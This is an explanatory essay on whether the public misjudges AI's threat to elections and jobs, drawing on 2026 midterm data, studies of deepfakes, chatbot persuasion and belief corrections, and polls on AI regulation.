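In March 2026, eight months before the US midterm elections, pollsters asked 1,591 Americans how likely AI-generated political content was to spread misleading information about those elections. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85% thought this likely or very likely, including more than 80% of each party's supporters.

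The forecast was correct, but a single misleading ad would have been enough to make it true. In the race for a Senate seat in Texas, Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad with an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender.

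People can expect misleading content without expecting it to do much harm. When Marist asked about the biggest threat to safe elections, 26% chose misleading information, down from 35% in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 34% of adults thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true, while 22% thought it would make it easier and 43% expected no difference.

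Whether people overestimate the threat depends on how much AI misinformation exists, how many people see it, and whether it changes their beliefs or votes. The amount can grow a lot without affecting votes, for example if most fakes have no audience or only amuse people who already agree with them.

### How much exists, and who sees it?

The largest count comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users correct misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) examined about 152,000 notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that concerned an image or video. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into three types. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images and 87% for videos.

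| Type of misleading post | Share of images | Virality, images | Share of videos | Virality, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real picture, misleading context | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Virality here is a type's share of the most popular 1% of posts each month, divided by its share of all posts in the dataset. AI-generated images appeared among the most popular posts 1.56 times as often as would be expected from their share of all posts.

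Most of the misleading pictures were real, such as old photographs presented as current news. But the shares cover the whole period, and AI-generated posts have increased quickly, with jumps when companies released new image and video generators, so AI's share is probably higher now.

These are shares of flagged posts, so they can't show what fraction of all posts on X is fake. They also leave out fakes good enough to go unnoticed. AI-generated videos typically went 11.3 hours before their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos in a misleading context. If a fake needs a larger audience before someone recognises it, the dataset will be missing many unpopular fakes, and the virality figures for AI will be too high. Part of the increase over time could also come from growing suspicion, since users who have learned to look for AI will write more notes about it, some of them mistaken.

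Popularity is also a poor measure of belief. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people responded to AI-generated posts mostly with likes, rather than replies or reposts. Someone can like a picture of a politician riding a dinosaur without being deceived. But X showed no correction under nearly two thirds of the flagged AI videos, because raters never agreed on a note for them.

Professional fact-checkers have recorded a similar rise. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Agência Lupa counted 160 fact-checks of AI-made falsehoods in 2023, 578 in 2025, and another 205 in 2026 by March. The 2025 figure is fewer than two a day worldwide, while the X dataset contains roughly 22,000 notes about AI-generated posts from a single network. Like a count of AI incidents, a count of fact-checks depends on how many cases people record. Without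 the total number of fact-checks in each year, the count also can't show whether AI's share of falsehoods has grown.

The best evidence on who sees misinformation predates generative AI. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) build on findings like this in *Misinformation reloaded?* to argue that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before AI, and that demand limited their spread. If they are right, a tenfold increase in supply would mostly give the same small group more to choose from.

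That argument is weaker for political ads, which campaigns pay to show to people who never asked for them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. For 2026, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 ads and about $20 million in spending by May, and 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. By 11 October, the project had found 220 ads and $137 million in spending. The final figure was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

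The researchers found these ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals themselves. They call their total an undercount, since nobody can spot every use of AI and more than 70% of the ads had no disclaimer. But the total is too broad as a count of misinformation, because some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. The $187 million spent on the ads also paid mainly for airtime, and it would be less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in total political ad spending that the advertising tracker AdImpact forecast in 2025 for the election cycle.

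### Has it changed votes?

Before the 2024 elections, officials and technology companies prepared for what The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) calls an "AI apocalypse" that never came. The best-known American fake that year had little effect. It was a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary.

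Much of the AI content in 2024 was not meant to fool anyone. In Indonesia, the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, a dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates, according to NPR (2024). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes worldwide that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

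The 2026 midterms were a harder test because AI tools were far better and campaigns were much less reluctant to use them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

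Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the ads did nothing. Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, so he might have won by more without them. An effect large enough to matter could also be too small to detect in the results. Suppose 60% of voters see a deceptive ad and 0.7% of them switch sides because of it. The candidate it attacks loses 0.42 percentage points of the vote and the opponent gains as much, so the margin shifts by 0.84 points. That would decide a very close race, but a pollster would need about 54,000 respondents to measure a candidate's support to within 0.42 points.

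Experiments can detect smaller effects because researchers randomly assign who sees what. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments using ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an ad changed people's voting intentions by less than one percentage point. The effect was similarly small regardless of what the ad contained or who watched it.

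KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes swayed opinion as much as real media and people rated them at least as credible. This suggests that we can't rely on viewers to see through fakes. But if a fake is only as persuasive as a real video, and real campaign videos change very few votes, then most fakes will change very few votes too.

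This reasoning overlooks that a fake can show something a candidate never did, such as taking a bribe, which real campaign videos cannot. A shocking fake released the night before an election, too late to be corrected, could have a much larger effect than the average ad. No such fake has clearly decided a national election so far, but a few years of elections are a short record for judging rare events.

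Conversations with chatbots may be more dangerous than videos. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of an ad. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

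These participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot for several minutes, which undecided voters may rarely do in ordinary life. The results show that AI can change people's minds when they listen to it, but not how often they will listen.

Foreign governments already use AI for propaganda, but with mixed success. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the Russian campaign's claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published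 or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

In both campaigns, the parts that worked relied on old methods, such as front organisations and gullible editors. AI probably made the work cheaper. But OpenAI can only report campaigns it catches on its own service, and the most skilful operators may be running models on their own computers. An official denial also shows only that a claim reached officials, who may have denied a rumour few voters had heard.

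AI misinformation is growing fast and some of it reaches a large audience, but so far researchers have not found that it has changed many votes. Anyone who expected AI fakes to decide the 2024 or 2026 elections overestimated the threat. It is unclear how many people expected this, because questions like Marist's cover only whether the content would spread.

### The belief that other people are gullible

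People may fear misinformation partly because they expect it to influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983, after noticing that people had the same expectation about propaganda and advertising. He also thought people act on this expectation. For example, a parent who feels immune to violent films may still want the government to ban them for the sake of other people's children.

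In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi tested whether this effect could explain fear of misinformation. They surveyed about 600 people in Britain and 600 in the United States. The more vulnerable participants thought others were compared with themselves, the more dangerous they considered misinformation, and this was the strongest predictor of their fear. Their view of distant others mattered more than their view of friends and family. Dislike of new technology predicted fear only weakly and inconsistently. Participants who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation.

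Mastroianni and Gilbert found the same contrast between strangers and acquaintances in beliefs about moral decline, and selective news could help to explain both.

Altay and Acerbi's result is a correlation, so fear of misinformation may lead people to think others are gullible, rather than the reverse. Someone who reads that misinformation is everywhere might conclude that others must be falling for it. The third-person effect, in which people think others are more gullible than they are themselves, also doesn't show that people overestimate the danger. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, people rate their own gullibility at 3 on average and everyone else's at 6. These averages can't both be right, because they describe the same people. But if the true average is 6, people judge the public correctly and underestimate their own gullibility.

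There is good evidence that people overestimate their own ability to judge news. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (2021), Lyons and colleagues asked more than 8,000 Americans to judge whether headlines were accurate and to estimate how well they had done compared with others. About three in four overestimated their rank, and the average respondent's estimate was 22 percentiles too high. The most overconfident were also more likely to visit untrustworthy websites. At least some of the third-person effect therefore comes from people underestimating the threat to themselves.

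However, 43% of American voters said in October 2026 that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign, according to *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026). This is a doubtful measure of deception. It leaves out everyone who still believes a fake, and it may include people who were briefly unsure about a video or who wrongly decided that a real ad was AI-generated.

### Real pictures that people take for fakes

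People can also make the opposite mistake and reject something real. Public warnings about deepfakes rarely mention this risk, and may increase it.

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures, videos and audio clips, and others judge whether AI made them. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a year of posts, mostly from after May 2025. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges the forum to guess it. Elmas had both a verified answer and a group verdict for 285 of these posts, and the forum was right on 72.3% of them. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-made items (20%), but called 55 of the 166 real ones AI-made (33%).

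The forum also became more suspicious. The odds that it would mistake a real item for a fake rose by about 16% a month, but it caught a growing share of the AI-made items, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. Members seem to have become more willing to call items fake without becoming much better or worse at telling real from fake.

Prevalence-induced concept change predicts the opposite, that people become stricter about what they call fake as fakes spread. Perhaps the forum's members were responding more to news about better image generators than to the mix of posts they saw.

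People who join such a forum are probably more suspicious than most. They also see unusually hard examples, because someone who wants to stump the forum will choose a real photograph that looks strange. We therefore can't use the forum's error rates to estimate how often ordinary people reject real pictures. But if most pictures are real, even a fairly skilled viewer will often be wrong when they call one fake.

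Suppose AI made 10% of the images a viewer sees, and the viewer judges 80% of both kinds correctly. Out of 1,000 images, the results would be:

| | Viewer says "fake" | Viewer says "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI-made images | 80 | 20 |
| 900 real images | 180 | 720 |

The viewer calls 260 images fake, but 180 of them are real. About 69% of the "fake" verdicts are therefore wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of the "real" verdicts. A second viewer who trusted every image would be right 90% of the time, more often than the skilled viewer, but would never catch a fake.

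Most people are probably less accurate than this. Epoch AI found that people judged recent AI-made images correctly 54% of the time. If they did no better on real images, 88% of their "fake" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 79% at the forum's error rates.

These results depend on the share of images that are fake, which nobody knows for the internet as a whole. If AI made half of the images, only 20% of the skilled viewer's "fake" verdicts would be wrong. Suspicion is therefore more reasonable when fakes are more common, and when a video comes from an anonymous account rather than a news agency. Checking where an image came from is also better than inspecting details such as fingers. Elmas found that only 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced the item to its source, while 70% relied on visible or audible features.

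Too much suspicion makes real evidence less useful. People may dismiss a genuine photograph of a war crime, and a politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the recording. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports experiments on this with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but mostly not among people who had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were rare, so false denials may now work better against video.

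In AP-NORC's 2026 survey, 29% of adults said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 60% if it was based on data. Only 26% said they would be unlikely to consider it factual after seeing a photograph or video. Americans haven't stopped trusting photographs and videos, but without earlier figures for this question, we can't say whether they trust them less than they used to.

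### Would vote studies notice a loss of trust?

The most serious objection to dismissing the threat is that researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of harm. Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worry that voters will begin to doubt real information as well as believe fakes. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, which makes it hard to vote based on facts. After the 2024 elections, NPR quoted a similar view that so much information pollution had made people start to give up.

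An experiment on votes would miss a general loss of trust in the news. If deepfakes lowered everyone's trust by two points a year because everyone heard about them, a researcher who showed a deepfake to half of a sample would find the same low trust in both halves and conclude that deepfakes have no effect. Supporters of both parties might also lose trust equally, which would leave the election result unchanged.

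There is some direct evidence for the mechanism. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. But Vaccari and Chadwick measured trust right after the video, so the effect may have faded within days, and it may not be bad for people to trust news on social media less.

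Surveys over longer periods suggest that Americans are finding it harder to tell what is true in elections. AP-NORC found that the share who find it easy to know whether information about the coming election is true fell from 38% in 2024 to 30% in 2026. The share who find it easy to know whether candidates are telling the truth fell from 36% to 25%. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, and chance alone would not usually produce falls this large in samples of that size.

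AI is not an obvious cause of these declines. The share who find it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell by eight points, from 71% to 63%, and deepfakes can hardly explain that. People may simply pay less attention to a midterm election than to a presidential one. When AP-NORC asked about information in general, the share who find it easy to know what is true barely changed, from 36% in 2024 to 37% in 2026, even though AI images became far more common and more realistic over that period.

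Trust in elections has also fallen, but unevenly. Marist found that 66% of Americans were confident in March 2026 that their state or local government would run a fair election, down from 76% in October 2024. Confidence fell by 16 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, but rose by 3 among Republicans, whose party had won the presidency in between. If AI fakes were the main cause, we would expect Republicans to have lost confidence too.

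## Do the same biases drive beliefs about AI, and does correcting them matter?

Similar errors can have different causes. A man may think crime is rising because he watches a lot of local news, and think AI is destroying jobs because his employer has just closed his department. Commentators often assume a single cause. Routledge, in *Want a more hopeful America?*, presents Americans' pessimism about AI as part of a general pessimism. He cites one survey in which at least two thirds expected the country to be weaker and more divided by 2050, and others in which more than half expected AI's effects to be largely negative. These need not be the same people. If the shares were 67% and 50%, anywhere from 17% to 50% of Americans could hold both views, and about 33% would if the views were unrelated.

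### The closest tests so far

Dang, Sedikides and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing for a common cause in *Juxtaposing Nostalgia and Declinism*. They measured declinism, the belief that things are getting steadily worse, by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Products are getting shoddier and shoddier". In online samples of 300 to 500 Chinese adults, people who believed more strongly in decline were less supportive of research on AI products or ChatGPT. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.43, so belief in decline accounted for between 5% and 18% of the variation in support.

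They also ran an experiment with 300 people. One group wrote about an event that suggested decline, another about a nostalgic memory and a third about an ordinary event. Support for AI research then averaged 4.83 on a seven-point scale in the decline group and 5.14 in the ordinary-event group, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.58).

Belief in decline probably didn't cause this difference. The nostalgic memory also strengthened people's belief in decline, by about half as much as the decline task did, but it didn't reduce their support for AI research. Writing about decline also made people feel much less connected to others, and once Dang and colleagues accounted for this, no direct effect on their support remained. Loneliness may therefore matter more than any view of history. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih,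 2026) describes an American study consistent with this, in which less lonely and less neurotic people thought better of AI.

In a much larger survey, the best predictor of whether people judged AI good or bad for humanity was whether they thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, of whom 33,803 judged AI either good or bad. Given one person who thinks AI is good and another who thinks it is bad, the full statistical model correctly identifies which is which about 77% of the time. Without the science question, the figure is still about 75%, because other answers carry much of the same information.

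This link could reflect a general outlook on progress, but the two questions are very similar, and a person's view of technology probably includes their view of AI. In one group of countries (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), optimism about science had no clear relation to views of AI, yet this group had the highest average share of favourable answers, at 66%.

In some groups of survey respondents, those who used news, the internet and other sources of information more regularly thought better of AI, which we would not expect if news were feeding their fears. But the measure combines news with email and conversation, so it is weak evidence about news alone.

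Worries about different AI dangers seem to go together. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts and found that voters commonly linked the misuse of AI to political and economic risks, and linked those risks to catastrophe, while experts treated the risks as more independent. Voters may have a general worry about AI that affects their answers about each danger. Even if they do, that would not show that the same worry affects their beliefs about crime or poverty.

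These studies show that gloomy people tend to like AI less. None of them checked anyone's beliefs against records or measured exponential growth bias, so they don't show that people who are wrong about other trends are also wrong about AI.

### People also underestimate failure

In *The Failure Gap*, the psychologist Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and her colleagues (2026) report that people underestimated how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. If most people were simply gloomy, they should overestimate it. According to the newsletter article *Mind the Failure Gap*, failures happened about 61% of the time on average, but people guessed 41%. They thought American airport security missed 14% of weapons, when the true figure was closer to 70%.

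Hedging toward 50% cannot explain why people would guess 14% for a figure of 70%. The choice of questions could matter more, since researchers who look for surprising failure rates will find them. But Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*, writes that people made the same mistake about competitive sports, where wins and losses have to balance. Another item, the newsletter's claim that 70% of wildlife has gone extinct since 1970, is less convincing because it looks like a misreading of an index that measures the average fall in the size of monitored animal populations.

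The researchers attribute these misperceptions to what people hear. They searched about 2.4 million news articles and found that failures were underreported relative to successes. This finding and the evidence that news dwells on the bad can both be true if reporters cover dramatic failures and ignore ordinary ones. People overestimated how common sexual misconduct was, which the #MeToo movement had made a common topic of conversation, but the same people underestimated how often women get heart disease or cancer.

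The availability heuristic would predict this. If it also shapes beliefs about AI, people should underestimate the frequency of quiet failures, such as a company chatbot that nobody ends up using, whereas general pessimism would make them overestimate it too.

### How to test for a common cause

A direct test would give the same 2,000 people two quizzes. One would cover about 20 trends unrelated to AI, drawn at random from official statistics, half of them improvements and half deteriorations. The other would cover about 20 facts about AI with known answers, again half good news and half bad. It could ask how often Waymo's cars injure people compared with human drivers, how employment has changed in the occupations most exposed to AI, and how much campaigns spent on AI-generated ads. Researchers would score each answer so that a positive error meant the person was too gloomy, and then estimate

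AI error = a + b × trend error + c × controls + noise

The controls would include general knowledge, trust in government and companies, and political views. The key number, b, measures how much gloomier people's answers about AI are when their answers about other trends are gloomier, among people who are alike on the controls.

Hedging could produce a false link, because someone who pulls every answer toward the middle will make similar mistakes in both quizzes. Mixing good and bad news cancels many of these errors. The researchers could also measure how much each person hedges by asking about neutral quantities, such as the share of people who own a washing machine, and add that measure to the controls.

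Short quizzes are noisy, which would make any real correlation look weaker. If only half of the variation in each set of scores reflects lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. Researchers could still detect that with 2,000 people, because chance would move the correlation by only about 0.04 either way. They should also report b without the control for trust, because gloom may make people trust government less, and adjusting for trust would then remove part of the effect.

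| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| b is clearly above zero, with and without controls | The same tendency to gloom affects beliefs about AI and other trends |
| b drops to about zero after adjusting for knowledge and hedging | Poorly informed people make errors about everything, with no common pessimism |
| b is about zero, although both quizzes measure people consistently | The errors have separate causes |
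| Trend errors predict concern about AI but not errors about AI | Gloomy people dislike AI more without being more wrong about it |
| A test of growth bias predicts errors about AI's falling price but not about jobs | One specific bias carries over, but general gloom does not |

Even a large b would be only a correlation. To find the cause, researchers could pay a random half of participants to read a month of news that reported slow changes as well as sudden events. If both kinds of error shrank, news would be a good candidate for the common cause. Correcting people's beliefs about crime and then asking about AI would be a worse test, because learning one fact may not change the habit that produced both errors.

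### Other reasons to worry about AI

People may worry about AI for reasons unrelated to misjudging trends, such as having used it and seen what it can do. Workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs to it, but an experiment suggests that trying the tools is not enough to frighten people. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. These people felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more. But a session in an online study is very different from watching AI do your job for a year, and AI has become far more capable since the experiment.

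Distrust may also shape beliefs about AI. In an early version of their study of Americans and Germans, the economist Melanie Arntz and her co-authors found that fear of automation was closely tied to people's trust in government and their political beliefs, especially in the United States. Flanders and Nungsari found that trust in institutions went with favourable views of AI in some groups, but confidence in government could go with less favourable views once they accounted for people's other answers. They suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust the authorities to control it, and others because they distrust the authorities and hope a machine will be fairer.

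Political identity seems to explain less. *What's scaring people about AI?*, a small study by Travis M., found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, and Pew found a gap of only 7 points between the parties. Partisan differences could still grow if politicians began campaigning on opposite sides of the issue.

People's broader values also predict very little about what they think of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their respondents into 11 groups by values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% among one group of religious traditionalists to 62% among one group of secular individualists, but group membership accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individuals' views.

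Narrower values may matter more, such as what people want from their work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. About a quarter valued their job mainly for the money, while a third valued the work itself. One worker in five would not quit even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. People who expected AI to harm work in their industry were more pessimistic about politics, and the difference was largest among those who valued their job for more than money. Someone in that group can be right about every employment figure and still dread AI, because a new job at the same wage would not replace what they valued in the old one.

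### What happens when people learn the facts

Outside AI, corrections sometimes change which policies people support. Eskreis-Winkler and her colleagues told people how common various failures were. According to *Mind the Failure Gap*, one in five educators withdrew their support for school suspensions after learning how many students break the rules each year. People who learned how many defendants miss a court date became less willing to jail them for it. Eskreis-Winkler also reports that managers extended paid leave for new mothers. Several of these policies punish a failure, and punishment may seem harsher once people know the failure is common.

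People can also be too optimistic about the past few decades. In three main studies with 1,340 Americans, Onyeador, Hudson and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Gender Economic Equality*) found that participants overestimated how economically equal men and women were in 2022 and how much progress there had been since 1973. Participants underestimated equality in the earlier years. Before any correction, people who overestimated present equality were less supportive of policies to help women.

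In the third study, Onyeador and colleagues told participants the true current figures. Those who had overestimated progress the most then supported such policies more. This suggests that the correction changed minds, but the size of people's errors was not randomly assigned, so those who made the largest errors may have differed in other ways.

The survey experiment *How Do Beliefs about the Gender Wage Gap Affect the Demand for Public Policy?* gives stronger evidence that beliefs matter. It found that changing people's beliefs about the size of the gap changed their support for equal pay laws and affirmative action. But differences in belief could not explain why Democrats and Republicans, or men and women, disagreed so much about these policies, so giving everyone the same figures would leave most of that disagreement in place.

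### Information about AI and jobs

The public has much to learn about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose one of three explanations of how models such as ChatGPT work. Only 24% chose the correct one, "prediction techniques", compared with the 33% expected from random guessing, even though a right answer could earn them money. Only about 12% gave a close estimate of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high.

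Several experiments have tested how learning about automation affects people's views. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation's likely effects on work. In the early version of the study, the findings were that automation would leave total employment unchanged. People became less concerned, but their policy views moved in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work.

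Information had a clearer effect when it was more personal. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxes and government handouts they preferred. Employers seem harder to influence. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers who were told how much of their work machines could do saw a greater risk of automation but did not change their hiring plans.

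Telling people the danger is close may not alarm them either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Perhaps they didn't believe the date, or had already made up their minds.

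In the largest of these experiments, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject.

| Change in percentage points, compared with reading nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
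|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement changed people's reasons almost twice as much as it changed their demand for action. All three statements slightly raised support for particular policies on regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. People seem to have taken in the message without working out which policies followed from it.

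The three statements were persuasion rather than correction, because nobody knows yet which is right. University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes another study of possible futures, in which people who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democratic institutions less than people who read that it would create jobs. Fear of job losses may therefore have political effects even if the losses never happen.

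### Arguments about catastrophe

At the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked 89 people to estimate the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, assuming that companies would go largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% during the event. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by only one range. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer.

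The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. It had little room to rise, but the share who strongly agreed went from 73% to 85%. The audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two authors.

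People who already know the subject seem harder to sway. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimate, and two lowered it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings about AI risk did not significantly change the views of people with training or work experience in machine learning. This could be because their views are well founded or because they are stubborn, and the experiment doesn't show which.

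### Why policy views move less than beliefs

A belief is usually only one of several reasons for supporting a policy. Suppose a correction lowers people's estimate of the share of jobs AI has eliminated by 20 percentage points, and each point of that estimate raises support for a tax on robots by a tenth of a point. The correction would then lower support by 2 points. If support starts near 50%, researchers need almost 10,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. Many experiments that find no effect on policy views may have missed a small one.

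People can also accept the same fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who learns that automation will not reduce total employment may decide that workers don't need help. Someone else may decide that retraining is worth paying for because there will be jobs to retrain for. If half of a sample becomes 5 points more supportive and the other half 5 points less, the average doesn't change. Arntz and colleagues found divided responses, which could hide effects in this way.

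Others accept that there is a problem but doubt that government can solve it. In the wage gap experiment, this pessimism appeared to limit how much a correction changed policy views. Some apparent changes in belief may also be shallow, because participants can repeat a figure they have just read without being convinced by it.

People's policy views changed most clearly when the new information was closely connected to the policy. The number of students who break the rules bears directly on whether to suspend them, and the risk to a worker's own occupation bears directly on how much support they would want if they lost their job. People need more steps to get from a figure for the whole economy to a view on policy. Americans who learned not to underestimate the growth of COVID-19 infections also became more supportive of social distancing, a direct response to that growth.

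People's policy views can also change without a matching change in their beliefs. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, the Britons who tried generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy but felt no more at risk themselves. They may have been thinking of other people's jobs.

### How long the effects last

Most of these results come from questions that people answered minutes after reading something. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about five points, so they could have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have overshadowed a short statement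 about AI.

Facts may affect people's beliefs for longer than slogans do. Americans who saw data on the racial wealth gap still gave higher estimates of inequality 18 months later. A figure is easy to remember and gives people something definite to replace their old guess with, while a politician's speech mostly reminds them of worries or hopes they already had. But AI changes so quickly that a figure may be out of date after 18 months.

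## What should misperceptions mean for democratic oversight of AI?

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, and most doubt that it would do the job well. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator leans Democratic, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center got a similar result earlier in the year, with 65% saying the government had done "too little". In an AP-NORC survey described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

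Majorities in both parties share these views, though they are more common among Democrats. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* gives the party figures for Annenberg's question, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the figures on confidence.

| View in 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October) | 66% | 74% | 61% |
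| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, February) | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, February) | 59% | 65% | 53% |

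The parties look closer when a poll question mentions no downside to regulation. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a poll by AIPI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, in which 72% of each party's voters backed mandatory safety tests before release, and more than 80% of each wanted a guaranteed off switch. Those questions mentioned no downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* covers a question that did. A majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans agreed than disagreed, but the parties were further apart.

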